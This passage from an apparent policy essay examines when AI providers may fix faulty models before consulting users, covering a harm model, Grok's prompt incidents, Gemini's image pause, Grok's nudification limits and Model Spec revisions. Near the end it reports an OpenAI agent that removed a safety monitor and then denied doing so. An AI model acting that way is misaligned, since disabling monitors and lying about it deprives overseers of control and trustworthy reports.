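- If the provider can consult in 3 days instead of 14, the fault has to do at least 30 units of harm a day to justify acting first.
- If reversing the fix costs almost nothing, acting first is better whenever the fault does more harm than the fix.
- If the fix removes only half of the fault, the break-even point doubles to about 28.6. An imprecise system prompt edit may well be a fix of this kind.

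### What the model leaves out

Providers rarely know *h* on the first night. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the fault does 100 units of harm a day and a 90 percent chance that it does 5. The average is 14.5, just above the break-even point. Acting first therefore has a slightly lower expected loss than waiting, 200 against 203, even though there is a 90 percent chance that waiting would have turned out better.

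In this example, the provider should instead start the consultation at once, spend the first day finding out how serious the fault is, and apply the fix only if the fault is serious. This lowers the expected loss to 92. If the fault is serious, the provider loses 100 from one day of harm, 130 from 13 days of the fix, and an expected 60 from reversal, which makes 290. If the fault is mild, 14 days of it add up to 70. Weighting these totals by 10 and 90 percent gives 29 + 63 = 92. This assumes that the provider can tolerate one day of the serious fault. If that day could kill someone, 100 units is far too low an estimate of the harm.

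The model also adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. Its 1,400 units could be two poisonings or a slight annoyance to millions of people. In the heart drug case, waiting harms patients while the fix harms carers, and a carer may reasonably ask why the company should decide for both groups.

In the model, consultation matters only as a way to find out whether the fix is good. People who think having a say matters in itself could add a penalty *v* for acting first. At *v* = 100, the break-even point rises from 14.3 to about 21.4 units a day. Strict proceduralists would reject even this, because it lets a large enough benefit override the right to be asked.

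### Consulting later is still consulting

Both options in the model include a consultation, and the only benefit of acting first is the harm prevented while the consultation runs. Urgency can therefore justify acting before consulting, but it does not by itself justify never consulting. A provider would need another reason for that, such as that the matter is trivial or that public discussion might show attackers how to exploit a security hole.

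This is also why the fix should last only as long as it is needed. A blanket refusal, for example, is no longer necessary once engineers have built a narrower repair, so the provider should compare the fix again with alternatives as they appear. Otherwise temporary fixes, each urgent when the company introduced it, can accumulate into permanent policy without anyone consulting the people it affects.

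Frequent incidents are a weak reason for a provider to hold emergency authority permanently. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people always need a strong central power because they are warlike by nature. Sorell sides with the more common view that even the threat of war justifies dictatorial powers only temporarily, if at all. The case for permanent powers is even weaker for AI providers, because frequent incidents are predictable. A company that deals with dangerous medical answers every few months can ask users between incidents how much help with doses they would give up for safety.

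### When the provider caused the emergency

OpenAI later called its decision to launch the April 2025 update "the wrong call". Critics may object that a company should not be able to use an emergency it caused as an excuse. Sorell holds that someone who has negligently put a life in danger has less excuse, or none, for the wrongs needed to save it. Similarly, the judges in the *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros* case wrote that even if a state of necessity had existed, Hungary could not have relied on it, because Hungary had helped to cause it.

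The objection is sound, but it does not show that the provider should have left the fault in place while it consulted. The users in danger on Sunday night had no part in the careless launch, and waiting would have made them suffer for it a second time. The provider must still act, but because it was careless it loses its excuse, and it is to blame for the harm the fix does to the carers as well as for the original bad advice. Hungary conceded that even a successful plea of necessity would not have freed it from the duty to compensate its partner, and a careless provider is in a worse position than a state whose plea succeeds.

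Carelessness has to mean more than helping to cause an incident, since every provider does that by releasing the system. Ignoring a specific warning is more careless than missing a vague one, and a second failure of the same kind is harder to excuse than the first. OpenAI's testers could hardly have inferred from a slightly odd tone that people would stop taking their medication, but the lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse.

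If urgency fully excused companies from consulting users, it would also reward carelessness. A careless company could launch without consulting anyone and then cite urgency to skip consultation again when it repaired the damage, while a careful one would spend weeks consulting before launch.

### Whether a plain defect needs anyone's consent

On one view, the necessity argument is not needed for most incidents, because the fix only makes the product work as it was already supposed to. A carmaker that finds its brakes fail in the rain does not ask drivers whether to fix them. Similarly, in April 2025 OpenAI was only making its product do what the Model Spec already said it should.

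Acting before consulting seems justified for small repairs. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with AI used by government agencies, argues that requiring full process for every minor adjustment would freeze deployment. It proposes requiring process only for material changes, those that significantly affect outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned. Its example of a material change is a model that based its decisions mainly on work history but relies on medical evidence after retraining. A provider using the same threshold could correct a misspelled drug name without consulting anyone.

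Even when a defect is obvious, the right fix may not be. Nobody wants a chatbot that recommends double the correct dose of a heart drug, but people can disagree about whether it should then refuse all questions about doses, which would clearly be a material change. What counts as a defect is also less clear for a chatbot than for brakes, because the provider wrote the specification that defines the fault.

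Lange argues that a company may revise an assistant on its own authority to comply with the law, prevent abuse, or protect minors and third parties, provided this is its real reason and it discloses the change. It needs a stronger justification when it acts mainly on its own view of what is good for users. In Lange's example, a developer makes an assistant push back against users more often because the developer thinks this serves them better. The developer announces the change and even expects to lose engagement, but Lange still sees a breach of good faith, because people who relied on the old assistant never authorized the company to improve them.

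Reducing flattery looks uncomfortably similar to that example because it also makes the assistant disagree more. The April 2025 rollback differs because most users had signed up long before the faulty update, so OpenAI was returning them to something close to the assistant they had chosen. Using the incident to make a chatbot much sterner than before would be harder to justify.

### Who decides that a matter is urgent

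The provider itself estimates the harm when deciding whether to act before consulting users, and it has its own reasons to hurry. Screenshots of a chatbot praising a silly business plan can badly embarrass a company while hurting hardly anyone. A provider can also underestimate the harm. The faulty GPT-4o update was popular, which gave OpenAI a reason to think the model's flattery was harmless.

Lange argues that a conflict of interest is wrong in itself, whatever the result. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she profits breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds. Lange applies this to companies with an interest in keeping users engaged, and the argument extends to a company protecting its reputation. In the *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros* case, the Court likewise said that a country pleading necessity is "not the sole judge" of whether the conditions are met.

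Lange's position, taken strictly, would condemn too many good fixes. A lifeguard who rescues a drowning swimmer partly to impress people on the beach has not wronged the swimmer. The company's motives matter little when outsiders can see the danger for themselves, as when several users post the same lethal advice, but they matter a great deal when the case for urgency rests on internal data that nobody else can check.

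Sending every urgent decision to an outside judge could take as long as consulting users. But a provider can commit itself before it knows whether a particular incident will embarrass it, for example by writing down what number and kind of reports will trigger a fix. When it acts, it can also record its estimate of the harm, so that others can later compare the estimate with what happened instead of taking the provider's word about the danger and its motives. Lange recommends documented grounds and audit trails for this purpose. US agencies may skip advance public comment for "good cause", but they must give their reasons.

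### An irritating tone and a slanted answer

The heart drug is an easy case for acting first, although not for every fix. Two other invented cases are harder.

Suppose an update makes a chatbot end every answer with three exclamation marks and a rocket emoji. If 100 million people use it daily and each suffers a millionth of a unit of harm, the total is 100 units a day, as much as the dangerous fault in the model causes. This is still not an emergency, because the seriousness of a harm depends on what happens to each person as well as on how many people it affects, and no one here has much of a complaint. The provider has time to consult users. It could also remove the additions without asking, as routine maintenance, but the justification would be that little is at stake, not that time is short. It should still check whether the complaints come from most users or only from the loudest.

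Now suppose users notice, ten days before a national election, that a chatbot describes one party's tax plan in its opponents' words. There is no time for a 14-day consultation, but people disagree about whether the wording does any harm. Some voters call it slanted, others call it accurate, and any new wording may strike still others as worse. In the model, a consultation would then have a high chance of reversing the fix, and *h* would be positive for some users and negative for others.

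The provider should correct checkable errors at once, such as a false tax rate or the wrong polling date, because such fixes are narrow and hardly anyone could reasonably object. For the wording of party descriptions, the least intrusive course is probably a temporary rule that treats all parties alike, such as giving each party's own summary of its plan next to its critics' main objection. Some voters would dislike even that, and consulting them after the election would be too late to undo any effect on their vote. But most election dates are public long in advance, so the provider could have asked users months earlier how its chatbot should describe party programs. It has little excuse for first considering the question ten days before the vote.

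## Undoing a change, switching off a feature, or setting a new rule

How much justification a provider owes for a fix depends on the type of fix as well as its urgency. Restoring last week's version returns users to behavior they already had, while an instruction to refuse certain questions may introduce behavior that is new to all of them.

### Three kinds of fix

A third kind of fast fix, besides rollbacks and stopgaps, is a new rule that makes the system treat some requests or users in a way it never did before.

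A fix is a rollback if it restores something the provider has already had in service. Otherwise, it is a stopgap if the provider has committed to ending it once a particular repair is ready, and a new rule if not. A provider can do any of the three by editing a system prompt, so the method does not determine the category. In the heart drug case, deleting a line that engineers added last week would be a rollback. An instruction to refuse all questions about doses until they repair the drug database would be a stopgap, and the same instruction with no planned end would be a new rule.

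With a rollback, the provider chooses among a few versions that people have already used and whose behavior is on record, so it doesn't have to make a new decision about how to treat users. Switching off a feature as a stopgap takes away something people were using, but it leaves open what will replace it, so they can still have a say before the lasting decision. Setting a new rule means making that decision. For example, someone at the company has to draw a line between the doses a chatbot may discuss and those it may not. Other reasonable people would draw it elsewhere, and it stays in place until someone changes it. A new rule is also the hardest of the three to reconcile with the requirement that a fix last no longer than the need for it.

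Other things being equal, temporarily switching off a feature needs more justification than undoing a change, and setting a new rule needs more than either. But switching off a chatbot's memory for a weekend could hurt a user with dementia more than a permanent rule against writing phishing emails would hurt anyone.

### Two small reversals at OpenAI

On June 6, 2025, OpenAI announced that it was rolling back a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, that it had deployed less than a week earlier. The company wanted the new version to improve answer length, but its automated monitoring detected more content flags, which mark possibly unsafe material.

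OpenAI announced the change in one sentence, without saying how many flags there were or what they concerned. That is little detail, but users lost only a change to answer length that was less than a week old, and probably few of them had come to depend on it. If OpenAI had instead made o4-mini refuse a whole category of questions, one sentence would have been far too little, because nobody outside the company could have checked whether it was the right category.

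The other case concerns how long a model works on a problem before it answers. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened this time for GPT-5.2 Thinking at the Standard and Light settings, after observing that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and corrected this on February 4, 25 days later. It left Standard short, having reduced it slightly further the day before. The correction therefore restored the settings OpenAI had intended, which differed from those users had in December. People who relied on Standard for difficult work had also lost working time, but OpenAI did not regard that as a fault.

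### Grok's altered prompt in May 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly when users of Musk's social network X tag it in a post. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked about a baseball pitcher's pay and got an answer that did not mention baseball.

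xAI traced the behavior to a change that someone had made to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The digressions stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and somebody deleted many of the replies. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it explained itself late on May 15. It had put the previous prompt back, and it promised a monitoring team on duty around the clock, stricter review of prompt changes, and publication of Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

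This reversal was easy to defend, because the altered prompt had run for only hours and people asking about baseball did not want to hear about South Africa. It is less clear whether restoring the prompt restored the behavior. That February, xAI had reversed another change, an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers on the subject stayed softer afterwards. In tests that April, Grok no longer named the two men as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that the company was also using other controls, such as further training.

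Something similar may have happened on May 15, when Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The South African digressions had already stopped by then. The Decoder suggested this may have been a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives. By May 21, Grok was answering from mainstream academic sources again.

### Authorized by whom

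xAI called the May change "unauthorized". Its statement, which Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes, explained that somebody had got around the review process for prompt changes and violated the company's policies and core values. In February, too, the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin had blamed an employee who "thought it would help".

Whether the person had permission under xAI's internal rules is separate from whether xAI had the standing, in relation to its users, to make Grok promote a political claim to everyone who tagged it. If two managers had reviewed and approved the same line, the baseball fan would have received the same answer and had the same complaint. Conversely, an engineer who restored the old prompt at 4 a.m. without permission might deserve a reprimand from xAI, but users would have had nothing to object to.

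The company's promises were mostly about preventing unauthorized changes. Stricter review stops a single employee from changing the prompt, but not a change that the leadership wants. Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI told Grok in its published prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. xAI did not describe that instruction as unauthorized.

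Whether an edit was authorized still matters to users indirectly, because a company that cannot control who edits its prompt cannot keep any promise about what the prompt contains. This includes commitments like OpenAI's on objectivity in system messages, which apply to authorized staff as well as rogue ones.

A defender of xAI could reply that newspapers have editorial lines and nobody thinks they need their readers' permission. Musk presents Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning, and people who dislike its politics can use another one. This is a fair point about a chatbot with an open political slant, but Musk also says that Grok is committed to political neutrality, so users who believe him have not chosen a slant. Grok also replies in public threads, where its posts are read by people who never chose to use it.

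### Old instructions as the fault in July 2025

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated the code behind Grok's replies on X. The next day, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Staff noticed that morning, and xAI disabled the bot at about 3 p.m., 16 hours after the update.

xAI published an apology and an explanation late on July 11, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces at length. The update had brought "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones the company had retired, back into use. Engineers ran experiments on the prompt, including ablations, in which they take out parts of it and see whether the behavior changes. They blamed lines that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep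 things engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, an instruction to match the tone produces more hate speech.

On this account, the incident was itself an unintended rollback, in which retired instructions came back into use in a setting that no longer suited them. A provider that restores an old version on purpose runs the same risk, so it should test that version again before relying on it.

Disabling the bot was a stopgap that ended within days. The repair that followed went well beyond removing the faulty lines. The Decoder reports that the updated prompt instructed Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and always assume bias in the media and on X. The warning about X addressed the fault, since Grok had been echoing posts there, but the warning about the media had no obvious connection to it.

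On July 15 xAI announced another repair, this time to Grok 4, which it had released the previous week. According to Willison (2025), Grok 4 had searched the web when asked for its surname and found the MechaHitler meme, and it had looked up what Musk or xAI thought when asked for its opinion. xAI added instructions to ignore outside sources about Grok's identity and to reason independently of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI and earlier versions of Grok. No earlier prompt contained these rules, but they were narrow and closely matched the faults, so users probably would not have objected.

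xAI had promised to publish its prompts, but when Willison looked into the July incident, he searched the history of the published prompts and could not find the line about offending people. Anyone who checked GitHub on July 7 would have missed that line, which xAI later blamed for the incident. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and Willison advised it to publish each prompt automatically on deployment.

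### The baseline problem

No provider in these cases had consulted users about the earlier version or about the change that replaced it. Rolling back the change does not make the earlier version any more legitimate, though the argument for rollbacks assumes that version is a fair one to return to.

People have adjusted to A. They have learned which questions it handles well, built habits or products around it, and had a chance to leave if they disliked it. Tolerating A is much weaker than agreeing to it, but it is a reason to prefer A to a version that nobody has tried. That is enough to justify rolling back to A for now, but it gives little reason to keep A permanently.

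The earlier version may also share the fault, as in April 2025, when the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored still flattered users. It can also be out of date. Suppose a provider discovers in November a fault that it introduced in March, and 30 percent of its users joined in between. Returning to February's version would be a rollback for most users, but for the newcomers it would work much like a new rule, because they would see behavior they had never seen before. They have the same kind of claim as everyone else to what they are used to. A rollback after a few days raises hardly any of these difficulties, but after eight months the provider may do better to repair the current version.

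Sometimes the earlier version is no longer available, even for comparison. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) put the same conversations about abortion to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 percent of its answers to the opening question. Grok 4.3 did so for 34 percent of the users who presented themselves as strongly liberal. The study could not establish why, and nobody can repeat the February tests because Grok 3 no longer takes queries. Users who preferred Grok 3's reticence can't return to it, and have only outsiders' records of how it answered.

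### Which version of Grok was neutral

The problem is worse if successive versions carried different political instructions. The New York Times applied system prompts that xAI had used at various dates through Grok's API and asked 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The table shows some of the results, as reported in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

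| Date in 2025 | State of the prompt | One of Grok's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 16 | In use two days after the South Africa incident | Would not say whether left or right had been more violent since 2016 |
| July 6 | Told Grok to be "politically incorrect" | The left had been linked to more violent incidents |
| July 8 | xAI withdrew that instruction after the Hitler posts | The number of genders is potentially infinite |
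| July 11 | Told Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly | There are only two genders |

By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, according to FlowingData (2025). On July 15, xAI rolled back to an earlier prompt that permitted politically incorrect answers, a permission it had withdrawn a week earlier because of the Hitler posts.

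None of these versions has a good claim to be neutral. The May prompt produced an evasive answer to a question that researchers have studied. The July prompts pushed in a direction Musk had publicly asked for. The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without these editorial instructions, and its answers were much closer to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. That similarity doesn't make it a neutral baseline, because a model without such instructions still reflects its makers' choices of training data and rewards. It would also have been a new product to most people who knew Grok from X.

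*Don't Change My View* (2025) presents a method for detecting when a change of prompt shifts a model's ideology. One experiment compared Grok 4's published prompt with a copy that the researchers had biased toward a conservative Christian worldview, and the method worked even on this long, complicated prompt. Such a test can show that two prompts lead to different politics, which would help outsiders catch an undisclosed change, but it cannot determine which prompt is fair.

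During an incident, a provider can avoid the question by choosing the fix that removes the fault and changes as little else as possible. In July 2025, xAI had identified a few lines through its own experiments. Deleting only those lines would have stopped the antisemitic replies without taking a new position on the media. However, a minimal fix preserves any slant the system already had. People who object to that slant have a real complaint, but it was no more urgent on July 8 than a month before, so xAI could have consulted people about it.

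### Google's pause of Gemini's images of people

Google released an image generator for Gemini in early February 2024. Users soon found that it produced inaccurate pictures of historical people, and Google switched off its ability to generate images of people about three weeks after the launch. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

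The pause was a stopgap. Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, called it temporary and said the feature would return after improvement and extensive testing. The pause was broad, since it also blocked a request for a jogger in a park. But the feature was so new that few people could have depended on it, and Google had no older version to restore.

On February 26, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have the feature back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). Six months later, in August, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that paying subscribers would get early access to generating images of people, starting in English. Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reported that free users began to regain the feature only around February 2025,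 so most people went without it for a year after it had worked for three weeks.

The feature also came back with stated exclusions, including photorealistic images of identifiable people and any depiction of minors. The first was not entirely new, since Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the original feature to avoid depicting real people. He did not mention minors, so that exclusion looks like a new rule. It may well be wise, but it is unrelated to the inaccurate historical pictures, and it meant a teacher could no longer get a drawing of children at a Victorian school.

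The repair also involved a question of values: what range of people should appear when someone asks only for a picture of a doctor. Users in different countries would answer differently, and Google had plenty of time to ask them during the six-month pause. In its August announcement, Google credited technical improvements, better evaluations, adversarial testing and "clear product principles", and mentioned listening to users only as something to do after the release.

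### xAI's limits on Grok's image editing

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photo of a real person and have Grok edit it to undress them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of resulting child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

xAI's first response, on January 9, was to restrict image generation and editing to paying subscribers. The theory was that subscribers are easier to identify. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Fortune (2026) that people can easily supply false details and use temporary payment methods. The measure was badly aimed in another way too. It took the tool from every free user who wanted a picture of a castle, and left it with any abuser willing to pay.

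On January 14, X announced that Grok's account on X would no longer let any user edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. X would also block the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where such images are illegal. Kapoor (2026) notes in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that by then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain and California had opened investigations.

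The January 14 limits were a new rule with no end date and no pending fix that would lift them. But they were easier to justify than many rollbacks, because the people they protected had never agreed to have their photos altered. A user who can no longer digitally undress a colleague in a photo has lost nothing he was entitled to, and it would have been odd to consult him. The presumption against new rules is weak when a rule protects third parties from serious abuse.

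Some of the details were debatable. A swimwear shop can no longer edit pictures of a consenting model, which is a legitimate use. Blocking image generation only where the images are illegal makes a woman's protection depend on the law where the user is, even though the picture can reach her anywhere.

The limits also worked poorly. Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualized versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 on January 27 and 28. The fall from 82 to 67 percent may mean little, since a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, and xAI would not say whether it had changed anything. Grok's public account on X did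 produce fewer such images than before. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all the prompts the reporters tried on them, so an effective rule was possible.

### When a stopgap has become permanent

Providers seldom announce that a temporary limit has become permanent, so outsiders have to infer it. The best clue is often the reason given for the limit. Google blamed a defect, so its limit could end once the defect was repaired. xAI restricted image tools to subscribers to deter anonymous abuse. The Grok account wrote that the tools were "currently" limited, but anonymous abuse will not go away, so by xAI's reasoning no repair would end the restriction.

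A missed deadline is another clue. The few weeks Hassabis had given were over by the end of March 2024, and Google should then have either explained to users what was still unfinished or defended the limit as a policy. A function that returns for some people and not others raises the same issue. After August 2024, Google evidently had a version it considered good enough for subscribers, so the state of the repair alone could no longer explain why free users had to wait. Google may have had a good reason, such as trying the feature on a smaller group first, but it was not the original reason.

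Providers could make the change visible by giving each stopgap an expiry date and requiring someone to renew it in writing. With a 30-day limit, Google would have had to justify its stopgap again about six times before August. If the stopgap disables a dangerous function, its expiry should require a decision rather than automatically switch the function back on. Otherwise, a missed renewal could restore the ability to digitally undress strangers.

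Some limits should become permanent, and affected people sometimes demand it. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament whom Grok users had targeted with sexualized images, asked the High Court in July 2026 to order "effective and permanent technical measures" against such images of her. She is also seeking damages, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (2026). The British regulator's inquiry into X was still open in October 2026, with no findings, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Until the European Union's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in early December 2026, xAI could have lifted its January limits as quickly as it had imposed them, subject to older laws. It can no longer legally let users undress people with AI in the EU.

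## Rewriting published behavior rules after a failure

If a model's behavior doesn't match its provider's published specification, the provider can retrain the model or edit the specification. When training accidentally teaches a model something that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI changes either the behavior or the Spec until they match. Editing the specification after an incident also changes the standard by which people judge the company.

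### How OpenAI revises the Model Spec

Staff from across OpenAI propose and approve changes to the Spec, and dozens have written parts of it. Revisions usually start from public complaints, problems that staff notice in testing, changes in safety policy, or new products. OpenAI reports that its staff often reach real consensus once they write down the tradeoffs precisely. But they all work for the same company, so their agreement is weak evidence that a lonely user or a worried parent would agree.

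OpenAI writes the Spec to describe how its models should behave up to three months ahead, so it usually contains some rules that they do not follow yet. After an incident, the company can therefore argue that the model was still catching up. Outsiders can check whether the gap has lasted more than three months, which is longer than OpenAI intended. They can also check whether the model moved away from the target, which a lag cannot explain. GPT-4o did this in April 2025, when an update made it more flattering.

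The Spec also leaves out some internal policy distinctions. If a fix changes only those distinctions, the public text stays accurate, and readers can't learn about the change from it.

### When the text changes to fit the model

Sometimes the text itself needs to change. The Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering hard calculations. Newer models learn to do this in training, so the advice became unnecessary, and nobody lost anything when the company dropped guidance of this kind.

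Amending a rule that a model has just broken is more troubling. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model flatter users, and kept its rule against flattery. If it had instead kept the update and rewritten the rule to permit "warm affirmation" of users' plans, the same replies would have complied with the rule. Users who objected could no longer have pointed out that the model was breaking OpenAI's own rule. They would have had to persuade the company that the new rule was bad, which is much harder.

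Amendments also affect compliance scores. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 20 of 100 test scenarios, and the company then rewrites the rules to permit 8 of those answers. The score rises from 80 to 88 without any retraining. OpenAI acknowledges a related effect in its own tests, where older models score slightly worse partly because the tests apply policies written after those models came out, but it believes most of the measured improvement is genuine. Scoring both the old and new models against both versions of the rules would separate the effect of the rule changes from changes in the model's behavior.

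Dated copies of old versions offer some protection. OpenAI keeps an archive in a public repository, starting with the second release of February 12, 2025, so a critic can look up which rule applied on the day of an incident. This helps people judge past conduct, but it does not help someone who suffers the same harm a month after the company has relaxed the rule.

OpenAI also publishes a changelog, but using it takes patience. The company announced in February 2025 that it would not write a blog post for every update. For *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worked from a document comparing the old and new texts, and found that the company had moved or reworded many passages piecemeal. One of the more important changes moved a rule on the side effects of a model's actions to a level where users can override it, and the changelog recorded this in a single line.

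### Anthropic's constitution

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic wrote that it expects parts of the document to look wrong in hindsight and intends to revise it. It also asks Claude models for comments on the text. Neither commitment gives users a role in revisions. A model might find a contradiction in the constitution, but it has no authority to accept a rule on behalf of its users. OpenAI, by contrast, has at least twice used answers from about 1,000 people when revising its own rules.

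The two documents also differ in how easily anyone can tell that a model has broken them. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A single white lie breaks a rule against white lies, but if a document describes an honest and caring character, a bad answer may be a lapse of judgment, and the description may still be accurate. A company that describes character has less need to amend its text after a failure, but its critics also have less to hold it to.

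### Six revisions in under two years

Six revisions of the Model Spec between February 2025 and October 2026 show how model behavior, the document's text and outside opinion have affected one another. The last column lists only the views OpenAI reported gathering.

| Revision | Main changes | What changed first | Whose views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 12, 2025 | More intellectual freedom; a new order of authority | The text | About 1,000 people in pilot studies |
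| September 12, 2025 | Rules for agents; a new top level of authority | Behavior, at least in part | About 1,000 people who ranked answers |
| October 27, 2025 | Delusions, mania and emotional reliance | Behavior, at least in part | Mental health experts, on the model update |
| December 18, 2025 | Principles for users under 18 | Probably behavior, in part | Experts |
| August 18, 2026 | Relationships with teens; false premises | Behavior, for the advice it removed | None mentioned |
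| October 29, 2026 | Five core values; oversight; side effects | The text, for the most part | The public, after publication |

OpenAI attributed the February 2025 revision to feedback, research and experience, not to any incident. The revision allowed models to discuss any subject, however controversial, unless doing so would cause significant harm. The Verge reported that the new text did not immediately change how ChatGPT behaved. The pilot studies influenced some of the changes, although OpenAI conceded that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

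The February text also reorganized the order of authority, which determines whose instructions a model follows when they conflict. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, some rules had previously stood outside that order. The new version put every rule inside it, so whoever held the top level, called Platform, could change the others.

In September, OpenAI renamed the top level Root and placed it above the System level, which includes system messages. Until then, the two levels had equal authority. A quick fix that an engineer adds to a system prompt now ranks below the Spec's most important rules. OpenAI can still rewrite those rules, but it has to do so in the published text.

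The September revision also added rules for AI agents when people were already using OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can take actions on a user's behalf. Under these rules, an agent should stay within the scope its user has agreed to and avoid irreversible steps where it can. The revision adopted "safe completion", an approach meant to make answers near a safety boundary more helpful than a refusal. OpenAI's report on public input, published two weeks earlier, indicates that this approach was already shaping its models.

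OpenAI described the December rules for teenagers as codifying how it already built products for them, which suggests that some of the behavior predated the rules. Under the rules, the model should refuse immersive role-play involving self-harm, refuse to help hide harm, and encourage teenagers in danger to involve parents or other trusted adults. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) credits expert guidance and developmental science. Curry (2025), in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, linked the change to growing pressure over teenagers' use of chatbots. OpenAI's announcements do not mention consulting teenagers.

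In August 2026, OpenAI added guidance on how the model should relate to teenagers and a section on being clear about what it can and cannot do. OpenAI did not mention an incident or a consultation in the release note.

The revision of October 29, 2026 was the largest since February 2025. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the new text and has asked members of the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes. By the definition used here, that request is not consultation on the October text, because OpenAI had already adopted it. It could become consultation on the next version if OpenAI reads the replies before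 drafting.

A week before that revision, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. It is unclear whether the incident influenced the revision, which tightened some rules for agents and relaxed another. Models must now treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even if a task looks like a simulation. But the older rule about controlling side effects moved from the root level to the user level, so users can now override it. According to an AI model that Mowshowitz consulted, this made no practical difference, given what users could already do, but he was still sorry to see the change.

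A change to ChatGPT on the same day shows how little the Spec's text determines the models' behavior. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces a notice that GPT-6 would become more concise and less flattering for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan. The main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans did not change, although the same Spec, including its rule against telling people what they want to hear, covered both groups.

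### The public in September, experts in October

OpenAI's September 2025 revision of its behavior rules drew on the public's rankings of sample answers. The October revision, six weeks later, extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. It also added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. OpenAI credited mental health experts with guiding the related model update and did not mention asking the public.

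One reason to rely on experts is that most people know little about mania. A chatbot's reply can harm someone who has not slept for four days and believes the television is sending him messages, and a psychiatrist knows better than most users what to avoid. But the public exercise had already shown that ordinary people can contribute to rules about mental health. When OpenAI analyzed the rankings, a researcher who read the participants' explanations inferred that they would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method, which searched the same kind of data for disagreements, missed this.

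Urgency justifies the earlier change in behavior better than it justifies the October text. OpenAI updated GPT-5 on October 3 to recognize distress better, and it had already begun routing some sensitive conversations to other models, so at least some of the protection was in place by October 27. The company could have published the new sections as a draft and asked for comments for a month while the updated model kept running.

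OpenAI had a good reason to ask users, because it made "Respect real-world ties" a root rule. In the Spec of that date, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it imposes root rules only when it believes they are necessary for the broad range of people who use its models, and that it prefers to put instructions at the lowest level, where users can easily override them, to avoid being paternalistic. A widower who talks to ChatGPT every evening for company may not want it to keep steering him toward other people, but he can't switch the rule off. Experts can tell OpenAI how often such a habit harms people, but not how much of that risk he should be free to take.

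OpenAI could answer that someone who already depends on a chatbot is badly placed to waive a protection against dependence. The same problem arose with flattery, which influenced the people rating it. This is a decent argument for a rule that individual users cannot override, but a poor one for leaving everyone else out of the decision. The company could have asked people who had stopped relying heavily on a chatbot, their families, and users who live alone and are content with how they use a chatbot.

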